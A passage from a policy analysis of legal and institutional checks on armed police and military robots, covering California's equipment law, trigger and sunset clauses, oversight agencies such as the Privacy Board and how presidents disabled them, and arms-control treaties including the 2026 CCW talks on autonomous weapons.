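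A 2021 California law covers armed and unarmed police robots along with other military-style equipment. It requires each police department to publish a policy for the equipment and get its elected local council to approve it. Lawmakers introduced the bill in February 2021, the governor signed it that September, and departments had to start seeking approval by May 2022. The process took 15 months because the law gave the job of approval to existing councils.

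San Francisco soon tested the law when its board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 in November 2022 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. The public vote caused an outcry, and the board reversed it a week later. The California law does not forbid such robots, so another council could approve them, but police can't deploy them without a public decision.

A 2015 North Dakota bill would have banned all weapons on police drones. After lobbying on behalf of the police, lawmakers narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, so it did not cover tear gas or stun guns. In Massachusetts, a 2023 bill would have banned people from putting weapons on robots, with exceptions for the military. The robot maker Boston Dynamics supported the bill, but it lapsed without becoming law.

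Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress on AI after November's elections, which gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. But the promises by state candidates that they describe concern data centres and digital surveillance, not armed robots.

| Measure | What it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons, in the 2027 defence bill | Military weapons that lack human supervision or a way to stop them | House and Senate negotiating; expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
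| House AI incident programme, in the same bill | Unreported AI failures in the Pentagon | Passed the House; same deadline |
| Insurrection Act of 2025 | Use of troops inside the United States | No vote since June 2025; expires on 3 January 2027 |
| Amodei's ban on domestic use | Fully autonomous weapons used by troops or police at home | Proposal in an essay, with no bill |
| Massachusetts robot bill of 2023 | Weapons mounted on robots | Lapsed |
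| California's police equipment law | Police use of robots without a council's approval | In operation since 2022 |

### Voting before the danger arrives

Amodei also explains why legislators hesitate to act early. A technology's effects are hard to foresee until they have become hard to manage, so an early law may impose pointless work and miss the real risk. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where following a fixed list of requirements could mean spending most of the effort on things that turned out to matter little.

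A trigger clause reduces that cost, because nobody has to comply until the event occurs. In 2005 South Dakota passed an abortion ban that would take effect if the Supreme Court ever let states impose one. The Court did so in June 2022, and the ban applied the same day. Police and prosecutors could enforce it immediately because they already knew how to enforce a prohibition. A trigger clause that relied on a new inspectorate would save less time.

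The arrival of AGI would be a poor trigger for a law on robots, since a government that wanted to avoid the law could deny that AGI had arrived. Lawmakers could instead tie the law to something that leaves records, such as the number of armed ground robots a government has ordered. The threshold would have to be low enough for the law to take effect before the government had enough robots for a coup. If 5,000 might be enough, a threshold of a few hundred would be safer.

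Who decides that the event has occurred matters just as much. The War Powers Resolution works like a trigger clause, starting a 60-day clock when a president sends forces into a conflict without Congress's approval. In 2026, as the limit approached in the war with Iran, the administration argued that a ceasefire had stopped the clock, and the president told Congress that hostilities had "terminated". CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reported that he later notified Congress that military action had restarted on 7 July. The House voted in July to rebuke him, but the Senate rejected a separate measure by 49 votes to 47. A clause on robots could let a court or an auditor declare that the threshold had been reached, and let citizens or state governments sue if that body failed to act.

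The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have started the AI Act's high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final law kept only the dates, which gave companies certainty but removed the Commission's option to start the duties earlier.

Sunset clauses, which make a law or power expire unless legislators renew it, help when the executive already has a power that might become dangerous. Congress gave many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an end date of December 2005. It then made most of them permanent and kept a few temporary, so the clause forced a debate but changed little at first. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the approaching expiry of the temporary powers helped push Congress to end the practice.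 The remaining temporary powers lapsed in 2020.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60% of members. A law could treat armed police robots the same way, with permission to use them expiring every year unless a growing majority renewed it. The end date should apply to the permission, because if the limits on the robots expired instead, a ruler could escape them just by blocking renewal.

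A president can still ignore a law that is in force. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported that the Trump administration had denied that Congress could impose some of the limits in the 2026 defence act, and had refused to follow others. It argues that Congress has to respond by withholding money, investigating officials or impeaching them. Withholding money works best before a president has the robots, because Congress can refuse to pay for them more easily than it can take them back. A limit written as a condition on buying armed robots would therefore be easier to enforce than one that applied only to their use.

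## New oversight agencies

Someone has to check whether a government is obeying a limit on its robots, and lawmakers often create a new agency for that kind of work. After the law passes, the agency still needs leaders, staff with security clearances and access to secret records. It restrains the government only once officials act on its findings. Some agencies have done all this in months. But a US board that Congress set up to protect civil liberties during the fight against terrorism took six and a half years to go from its founding law to its first major finding, and a president later disabled it in six days.

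### From founding law to first finding

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was slow to start. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed such a board in July 2004, and Congress created one that December, inside the president's office. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch 2012), a history written for Congress, reports that the president's next budget request included no money for it. The board first met 15 months after the law passed.

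The board was also too close to the people it was watching. The White House made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress, according to a press count cited in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruling in a later case about the board. One member resigned over the changes. In August 2007 Congress passed a second law, which replaced the board with an independent agency of the same name. The timings below start from that law.

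| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| President signs the new law | 3 August 2007 | |
| President Obama makes his first nominations | 5 January 2011 | 3 years 5 months |
| Senate confirms four members, one more than the board needs to do business | 2 August 2012 | 1 year 7 months |
| Members receive security clearances | 17 December 2012 | 4.5 months |
| Senate confirms a chair | 7 May 2013 | Almost 5 months |
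| Board publishes its first major finding | 23 January 2014 | 8.5 months |

The board spent about three-quarters of that time waiting for members. George W. Bush nominated some in 2008, but the Senate confirmed none of them, and Barack Obama made no nominations until almost two years into his presidency.

Ordinary administration caused the next delays. Members could not hear about secret programmes until they had clearances. Under the law only the chair could hire permanent staff, so the board borrowed two people from other agencies, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Semi-Annual Report* (2013). In January 2013 the board was still looking for an office and building a website, according to The Washington Times (2013). Its first executive director arrived that August, more than a year after the Senate had confirmed the first members.

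The board's powers are also limited. It may read the executive's records, including classified ones, but it can't issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. To compel anyone outside the government to provide information, it has to ask the attorney general to issue one. An inspector of police robots with the same powers would soon face this limit, because the manufacturer may hold the software and the test results.

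The board's first major finding, in January 2014, was that the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis and should end. The programme continued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion. Congress voted the following month to end the practice, nearly eleven years after the board was proposed.

Appointing leaders usually takes longest when someone with a say in the appointment is in no hurry. The Senate can confirm people quickly when its leaders want to. Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead the intelligence agencies just before a surveillance law expired in mid-June 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief*. The Senate confirmed him on 28 July, as MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* reported. The process took less than seven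 weeks, even though his hearing was about a month late.

### Seven agencies compared

The table compares the Privacy Board with six other bodies. Four have run operations or enforced rules on private firms. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers, the Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence services. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models.

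| Body | Founding event | Law | Opening | First use of power | Months from law to opening | Months from law to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | Took over the Army's nuclear plants the same day | 5 | 5 |
| TSA | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 19 November 2001 | 17 February 2002 | Took over airport screening the same day | 3 | 3 |
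| Department of Homeland Security | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003 | Absorbed most of its agencies, 1 March 2003 | 2 | 3 |
| CFPB | Financial crisis, September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | First penalty against a bank, July 2012 | 12 | 24 |
| Privacy Board | Proposal by the September 11 commission, July 2004 | 3 August 2007 | August 2012 | Phone records finding, January 2014 | 60 | 78 |
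| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Edward Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | 29 November 2016 | 1 September 2017 | Judges began approving warrants, June 2018 | 9 | 19 |
| AI Security Institute | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | None | 2 November 2023 | No legal powers; first test results in May 2024 | | |

Operating agencies with money and a crisis behind them tend to open within about a year, as all four of the American ones did. Bodies meant to watch the executive tend to take longer, and the Privacy Board took five years. This may be because the president or prime minister helps appoint the members of these bodies and has little reason to rush.

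The British commissioner is an exception. The prime minister makes that appointment, yet the office opened nine months after the law passed. The US surveillance court, which approves intelligence wiretaps, was ready in seven months. In October 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue banks and created a special inspector general to watch how the Treasury spent it. He started even faster, taking office ten weeks after the law passed and publishing his first report within about four months of it.

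An agency can start quickly even if its job is to watch the executive. Most of the agencies that did so took over people who were already doing similar work. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the wartime plants and their contractors, Britain's new office replaced three existing commissioners, and the surveillance court used sitting judges. The TSA had to hire more than 40,000 screeners, but Congress gave it a one-year deadline and enough money to meet it. The bank inspector's work was also urgent, because the rescue money was already being spent. The Privacy Board had no staff to inherit, no deadline for nominations and very little money.

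Anyone who can block appointments to a new agency can delay its work, even when the executive supports it. Obama wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but 44 Republican senators promised in 2011 to block any director unless Congress first weakened the bureau. Without a director, it could not supervise payday lenders and many other non-bank firms. Obama appointed one in January 2012 without Senate confirmation, claiming the Senate was in recess. The Supreme Court narrowed the president's power to make such appointments in 2014.

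A scandal helps an oversight agency most when its members are already in place. Government Executive's *Long-Sleepy Privacy Board Gets New Life After NSA Disclosures* (2013) credits Snowden's revelations with reviving the Privacy Board, and they did give it an urgent subject and public attention. But the Senate had confirmed the board's first members ten months before the disclosures, and the board had its first briefing on one of the surveillance programmes in January 2013.

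The British government opened the AI Security Institute without waiting for a law, and ministers could close it just as easily. AI companies let it test their models voluntarily. It examines companies' products, not the government's use of force. Its testers could be valuable to an agency that inspects police and military robots, but someone else would need the power to order the robots off the streets.

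These are seven hand-picked cases and a few extras, so they can only suggest which steps take the most time. Based on them, a law creating a robot inspectorate could set a deadline for nominations, start clearance checks as soon as the president names someone, let ordinary members hire staff before there is a chair, and move existing weapons testers into the new agency.

The British timetable would be fast enough in the middle case for robots. In June 2015, David Anderson, who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, recommended a single oversight body and approval of warrants by judges. The judges began approving warrants three years later. The Privacy Board took nine and a half years from proposal to first finding, which would be too late in all but the slow case.

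### How quickly a president can disable a watchdog

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the Privacy Board's three Democratic members and asked them to resign within two days. None of the emails gave a reason. By 27 January the two members who later sued had lost access to their board email accounts. Only one member remained on the five-seat board, and the law requires three for most business.

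The two dismissed members had been working on reports about facial recognition at airports and about Section 702, a law that lets US agencies monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress had to decide by April 2026 whether to renew that law, and they warned that the report on it would probably not be ready. The administration replied that the board could still finish existing projects and publish reports by its staff or by a single member. Even if that is right, a president had removed every member from the other party, and the one member he kept could not be outvoted.

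Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals of intelligence oversight board members were illegal. In 2007, Congress had given members six-year terms and deleted a line saying that they served at the president's pleasure. Walton said that letting the president dismiss members freely would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July 2025. It said that a law must explicitly restrict the president's power to dismiss members, and that this one did not, according to Bloomberg Law.

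The appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case about the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law governing her commission did explicitly protect its members from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of such agencies, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent and covered agencies that many people had regarded as a check on the president, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same day, the Court ruled the opposite way in a separate case about the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so it still allows exceptions.

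The Privacy Board's case was back before the appeals court on 17 November 2026, almost 22 months after the dismissals. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the members' lawyer again relied on changes Congress made in 2007. The members might also argue that the Slaughter ruling concerns agencies with executive power, while their board only investigates and advises. But one member, Edward Felten, could have served until January 2026 at the latest, so winning the case can't restore the time he lost.

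Trump also dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments, on 24 January 2025. He cited "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department (The Washington Times, 2025). His former office would be an obvious place to investigate misuse of military robots.

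In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law when he fired inspectors general. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Reyes still refused to reinstate the inspectors general, writing that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). A president who complied with the law could have removed the same people a month later.

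The dismissals of inspectors general did less immediate damage than those at the Privacy Board. An inspector general's office has a large staff and a deputy who can take over, so audits can continue, whereas a board without enough members can't vote. But the deputy knows the previous inspector general was fired and may choose safer subjects to audit.

A president can also try to dismiss an agency's staff. The CFPB's acting chief tried to dismiss 90% of its employees, and in February 2026 the full appeals court in Washington was still considering how far judges could go to stop him, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Shutdown Hearing Probes Courts’ Sway Over Trump-Era Firings* (2026). Filling vacant posts does not undo the damage. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed several nominees to oversight and workforce agencies, some of which the administration had already weakened, according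 to Newhouse's *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (2026).

There is a serious argument for letting presidents dismiss these officials. Voters choose the president, and an inspector whom no elected official can remove might block lawful police work for political reasons. The argument is stronger for agencies that give orders than for bodies that only find facts. A robot inspectorate would need to do both, since finding an unlawful deployment helps little if nobody can stop it. Under the Slaughter ruling, giving inspectors the power to stop robots would make it harder to protect them from dismissal by the president.

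### Giving the job to an existing body

Lawmakers can avoid most of the start-up time by adding duties to a body that already has staff, clearances and an office. The 2008 bank rescue allows a fairly clean comparison, because the same law created the special inspector general and told GAO, Congress's audit office, to report on the rescue every 60 days. GAO published its first report after 60 days, while the new inspector general took about 126 days. Congress also asked the surveillance court that year to review procedures under the new Section 702. The court approved the first set within two months of the law's passage, though the court itself had taken seven months to open.

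The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder for a president to control than an executive agency, because only Congress can remove its head. But because Congress holds that power, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that it can't give GAO's head executive powers, so GAO could expose an unlawful robot deployment but couldn't order it to stop. GAO also depends on the executive for information, and it lost a 2002 lawsuit against Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. The president nominates GAO's head for a single 15-year term. The last term ended in December 2025, and in November 2026 the Senate was considering Eric Ueland, a former head of Trump's congressional liaison office, as the next head, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026).

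The chief justice picks the surveillance court's members from judges who already hold office for life, and a judge can stop an operation before it starts by refusing to sign an order. But the court sees only what the government brings to it. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted to the court that officials had been searching phone records in ways it had forbidden, almost three years after the court first approved the programme. Judge Reggie Walton, who later ruled on the Privacy Board, dealt with the violations. In Britain, MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in 2019 that it had mishandled surveillance data, and a tribunal later found that the failings went back to 2014.

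A legislative committee can start soonest, because one chamber can create it without the president's agreement. The Church committee published its first major findings within ten months of its creation in 1975. But committees are weak when the executive refuses to cooperate. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. Committees also tend to scrutinize a president less when his party controls them. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, which will give committees more reason to scrutinize how the administration uses AI.

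| Who would check the robots | Who can remove its leaders | Could it order robots to stop? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New executive agency | The president | Yes, if the law says so | Slow to start, quick to disable |
| Defense Department inspector general | The president, after 30 days' notice | No | Depends on the defence secretary to act |
| GAO | Congress | No | The executive can withhold records |
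| Surveillance court | Nobody, short of impeachment | Yes, by refusing approval | Hears mainly from the government |
| Congressional committee | The chamber that created it | No | Depends on which party has the majority |

Forethought's policy paper proposes several ways to strengthen existing oversight bodies. Congress could require agencies to keep complete logs of their AI systems as official records, let whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress, and give GAO more capacity to audit military and intelligence AI. Software could send signs of suspicious behaviour directly to a committee or a court like the surveillance court, so that they wouldn't have to wait for agencies to report their own misconduct. The paper also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed its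 founding law, so bringing it back would mainly take money.

Automatic reports are only as reliable as the software that sends them, which the executive would probably run. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, is pessimistic about such oversight. He borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that even its designers can't fully explain, used inside secret programmes. He adds that cyber operations and autonomous weapon strikes can be over in milliseconds, before anyone could review them.

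Speed is less of an obstacle to overseeing robots that police a crowd, because a ruler needs hours to decide to send them, move them and keep them there. In Seoul, two and a half hours passed between the declaration of martial law and the Assembly's vote against it. A judge on night duty could approve or refuse a deployment in that time, as judges already do with urgent warrants. If the ruler was willing to ignore the judge, a refusal would work only if it also prevented the robots from using force, for example by withholding a code that they need and the court controls. This would require a law, and engineers would have to install the lock before the robots entered service.

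## Arms-control treaties

A treaty is an attractive check on armed robots because international inspectors answer to many governments, whereas a president can dismiss a domestic inspector. But other governments have to agree to a treaty, which has taken from under two years to almost three decades. In addition, most arms-control treaties govern war, so they place few limits on what a government may do to its own people.

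### From agenda to first inspection

An arms-control treaty starts with someone getting a proposed limit onto the diplomatic agenda. Negotiators then agree on a text, and governments sign it. Each government later ratifies the treaty, or formally accepts it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it. Under some treaties, inspections then begin.

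Most of the signature and entry-into-force dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements*. The agenda dates are a matter of judgement, because people usually discuss an idea for years before a government formally proposes it.

| Treaty | On the agenda | Talks began | Signed | In force | First inspection | Signature to force | Agenda to force |
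|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | April 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | None | 2 months | 9.5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | From 1972 | 20 months | 11.4 years |
| Biological Weapons | 1968 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | None | 35 months | About 6.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons | 1968 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 51 months | About 29 years |
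| INF (medium-range missiles) | December 1979 | Autumn 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6 months | 8.5 years |
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 40 months | 12.6 years |
| START II | June 1992 | 1992 | January 1993 | Never | None | | |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | April 1954 | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | None | | |
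| Ottawa landmine ban | October 1996 | Early 1997 | December 1997 | March 1999 | None | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| Cluster munitions ban | February 2007 | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | None | 20 months | 3.5 years |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 10 months | 1.8 years |

The nine treaties in the table that entered into force took a median of 8.5 years to do so after reaching the agenda. The median time from signature to entry into force was 20 months, so most of the process usually came before signing. Some treaties outside the table took longer. African governments called for a nuclear-free zone in 1964, and their treaty entered into force in 2009.

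A treaty's limits may not apply until years after it enters into force. The INF parties took three more years to destroy the banned missiles, and New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits.

### What makes a treaty quick or slow

How quickly a treaty takes effect depends more on how many governments can each block it than on how many eventually join. The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and dozens of other countries also joined. The landmine ban needed ratification by any 40 countries, so no single country could block it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect without ratification by 44 named countries, each of which can therefore block it. Russia cancelled its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine. One of the nine is the United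 States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

The number of countries able to block a treaty can grow after it is signed, as it did with START. Five months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, the Soviet Union broke up, leaving weapons covered by START in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All four became parties, and Russia refused to complete ratification until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine held out for compensation and security assurances until November 1994.

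A treaty between only two countries can also fail. The United States and Russia negotiated START II in less than a year, but the US Senate took three years to approve it and the Russian parliament took seven. Russia's approval depended on the United States staying in an older treaty on missile defence. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect.

Verification is the other big source of delay. East and West argued for years about how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union to check for secret underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Countries could detect other tests from outside, so the final talks in Moscow took ten days. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades.

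The Biological Weapons Convention was quick to set up for a similar reason, since it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, joined it, and then expanded a secret programme that Boris Yeltsin admitted to in 1992.

Autonomous weapons would be hard to inspect. Under START, satellites gathered most of the information, because missile silos are large and do not move. A robot that waits for a human operator's command and one that chooses its own targets may look identical and differ only in software, which a government could change after the inspectors left. A treaty that capped the number of armed robots would be much easier to check than one that required human control.

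Leaving out reluctant countries also saves time. France and China never signed the Limited Test Ban. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have required them to give up nuclear weapons. The United States took part in the landmine talks but did not sign after the others refused to let it keep using mines in Korea for a time. The landmine and cluster munitions bans each took less than four years, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

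### New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention

New START was the quickest of the eleven treaties to enter into force. It replaced START, which was due to expire in December 2009. American and Russian officials had discussed a successor since 2006 without result, because the Bush administration thought that former enemies no longer needed rules as detailed as START's. The Obama administration opened negotiations in April 2009, and the two presidents signed the treaty a year later. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and inspections began two months after it entered into force.

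They could move that fast because they had been inspecting each other's missiles under START for 15 years and reused many of its methods and definitions. It also helped that the cuts were modest. A first treaty on armed robots would have no older treaty to build on.

New START was also short-lived. The parties suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia stopped taking part in verification in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, after 15 years in force and nine years of inspections.

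The Chemical Weapons Convention took 16 times as long, if both treaties are timed from the agenda dates above. Diplomats in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons together in 1968. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because few armies relied on them and states could ban them without inspections. Chemical weapons were harder to ban, because the factories and ingredients used to make them also make pesticides and plastics, and governments had to let foreign inspectors into private companies.

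The chemical weapons talks got a working group in 1980, but their progress depended on events elsewhere. Iraq used poison gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population during the 1980s. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile until every country that could make chemical weapons had joined. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it within three days in January 1993. The 65th ratification, which started the countdown to the treaty taking effect, came almost four years later.

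Setting up the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention caused hardly any delay. A preparatory commission began work in The Hague in February 1993 and hired and trained inspectors while governments were still ratifying the treaty. The first inspections took place about five weeks after the convention entered into force. An agency for police robots could save years in the same way if governments paid for it before it had legal powers.

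The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another. No government is known to have requested one, although several have accused others of cheating. This suggests that governments hesitate to use intrusive powers against each other.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

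The parties first put lethal autonomous weapons on their agenda in November 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before the parties set up a formal expert group. The group's later instructions, quoted from official records in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025), changed very little over five years.

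| Decision | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Informal meetings to "discuss the questions" |
| December 2016 | A formal expert group |
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "a set of elements of an instrument", with its legal status left open |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 |

Support for a treaty grew outside the consensus rule. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. That autumn, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 156 states backed a resolution calling for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiation". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that the CCW's annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes.

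The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a definition that could be a first step towards treaty talks. The group weakened the text to reach consensus. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), drawing partly on the Guardian, reported that American and Russian delegates edited the draft for about 15 hours and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

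The Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November was supposed to decide what came next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the proposal was cut back. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

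On Friday the majority began to make concessions, and the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the text at about two on Saturday morning, the parties were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

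The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years to develop a document, but did not specify its content. The group may also recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

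Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, says that Washington and Moscow both got what they wanted. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026) cites diplomats quoted by the Guardian, who said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. It adds that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran were among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Russia's consent alone might therefore have led to talks, but not necessarily to strong rules.

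The parties to the CCW adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing up unexploded munitions, though it didn't ban anything, so Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine slightly overstate the case when they report that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. That protocol took three years to enter into force, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers took almost as long. If the parties agreed on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, it might bind its first members around the end of 2031, 18 years after the subject reached the agenda. If AGI arrived in 2028, that would be too late in the fast case for robots.

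### What the treaties allow at home

Even a strong CCW protocol would probably not cover robots sent against protesters, though it might cover those used against organised rebels. The convention originally applied only to wars between states. The parties extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins its draft definition of an autonomous weapon with the bracketed words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW".

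Governments usually accept limits on their weapons to limit another country's. A country is safer if a rival scraps its missiles, but it gains much less if the rival scraps its riot robots, and it may want to keep riot robots of its own.

The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly sets different rules for war and policing. It forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it for "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

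Governments have stretched that exemption. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement. The convention's members closed this part of the gap 19 years later, in December 2021, when they voted that the exemption does not cover using such chemicals as aerosols.

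The Chemical Weapons Convention protects people from their own government's use of the worst chemicals, because it bans possession as well as use. A member that keeps nerve agent breaks the treaty whether it plans to use it against an invader or its own citizens. The landmine and cluster munitions bans likewise forbid use "under any circumstances". A treaty that banned the possession of autonomous weapons designed to attack people would therefore also limit what a ruler could do at home.

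But such a ban would be harder to get for robots. Police have little use for landmines, whereas many governments already use unarmed police robots and may want to arm them later. These governments would probably ask for a law-enforcement exemption like the one for tear gas. Negotiators who wanted to restrain domestic use would have to refuse the exemption, even if some countries then stayed out of the treaty.

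### Inspectors inside prisons

Human rights treaties govern how a state treats its own people, and one of them provides for inspections. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture created a body of independent experts who can visit prisons, police stations and other places of detention without warning and interview detainees in private. Member states must also set up national inspection bodies within a year of joining. A similar body could visit police robot depots, count the robots and read their logs.

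Costa Rica formally proposed the protocol in March 1980. Governments put it aside until they had finished the convention in 1984, and a working group took it up only in 1992. Some governments objected to allowing visits without consenting to each one. The General Assembly adopted the text by vote in December 2002.

European governments built a nearly identical system much faster, inspired by the same Swiss campaign.

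| Stage | European torture inspectors | UN torture inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | September 1983 | March 1980 |
| Text adopted | June 1987 | December 2002 |
| In force | February 1989 | June 2006 |
| First visit | May 1990, Austria | October 2007, Mauritius |
| Build time | 6 years 8 months | 27 years 7 months |

About 21 governments negotiated the European version, and almost all of them already accepted the authority of a regional human rights court. The UN version needed support from governments that had much more to hide. A regional treaty on police robots would be quicker to agree than a global one, though it would most easily attract the governments least likely to misuse the robots. The treaty might still help if it stayed in force after a later change of government.

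Such inspectors can't order anyone to stop. The UN experts report confidentially unless the government agrees to publish or refuses to cooperate. In October 2022 they suspended a visit to Australia because officials in New South Wales had refused them entry to some sites. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty.

The protocol also lets a government temporarily refuse a visit to a particular place on grounds such as national defence, public safety or serious disorder there. A ruler who had just sent robots into the streets could cite all three grounds. Rules for inspecting such robots would need to let inspectors in during an emergency, when governments are least willing to allow it.

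### Faster routes and their costs

*Provisional application* means that governments follow a treaty before it enters into force. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and promised to apply it provisionally at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, less than six weeks after the attack and two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria.

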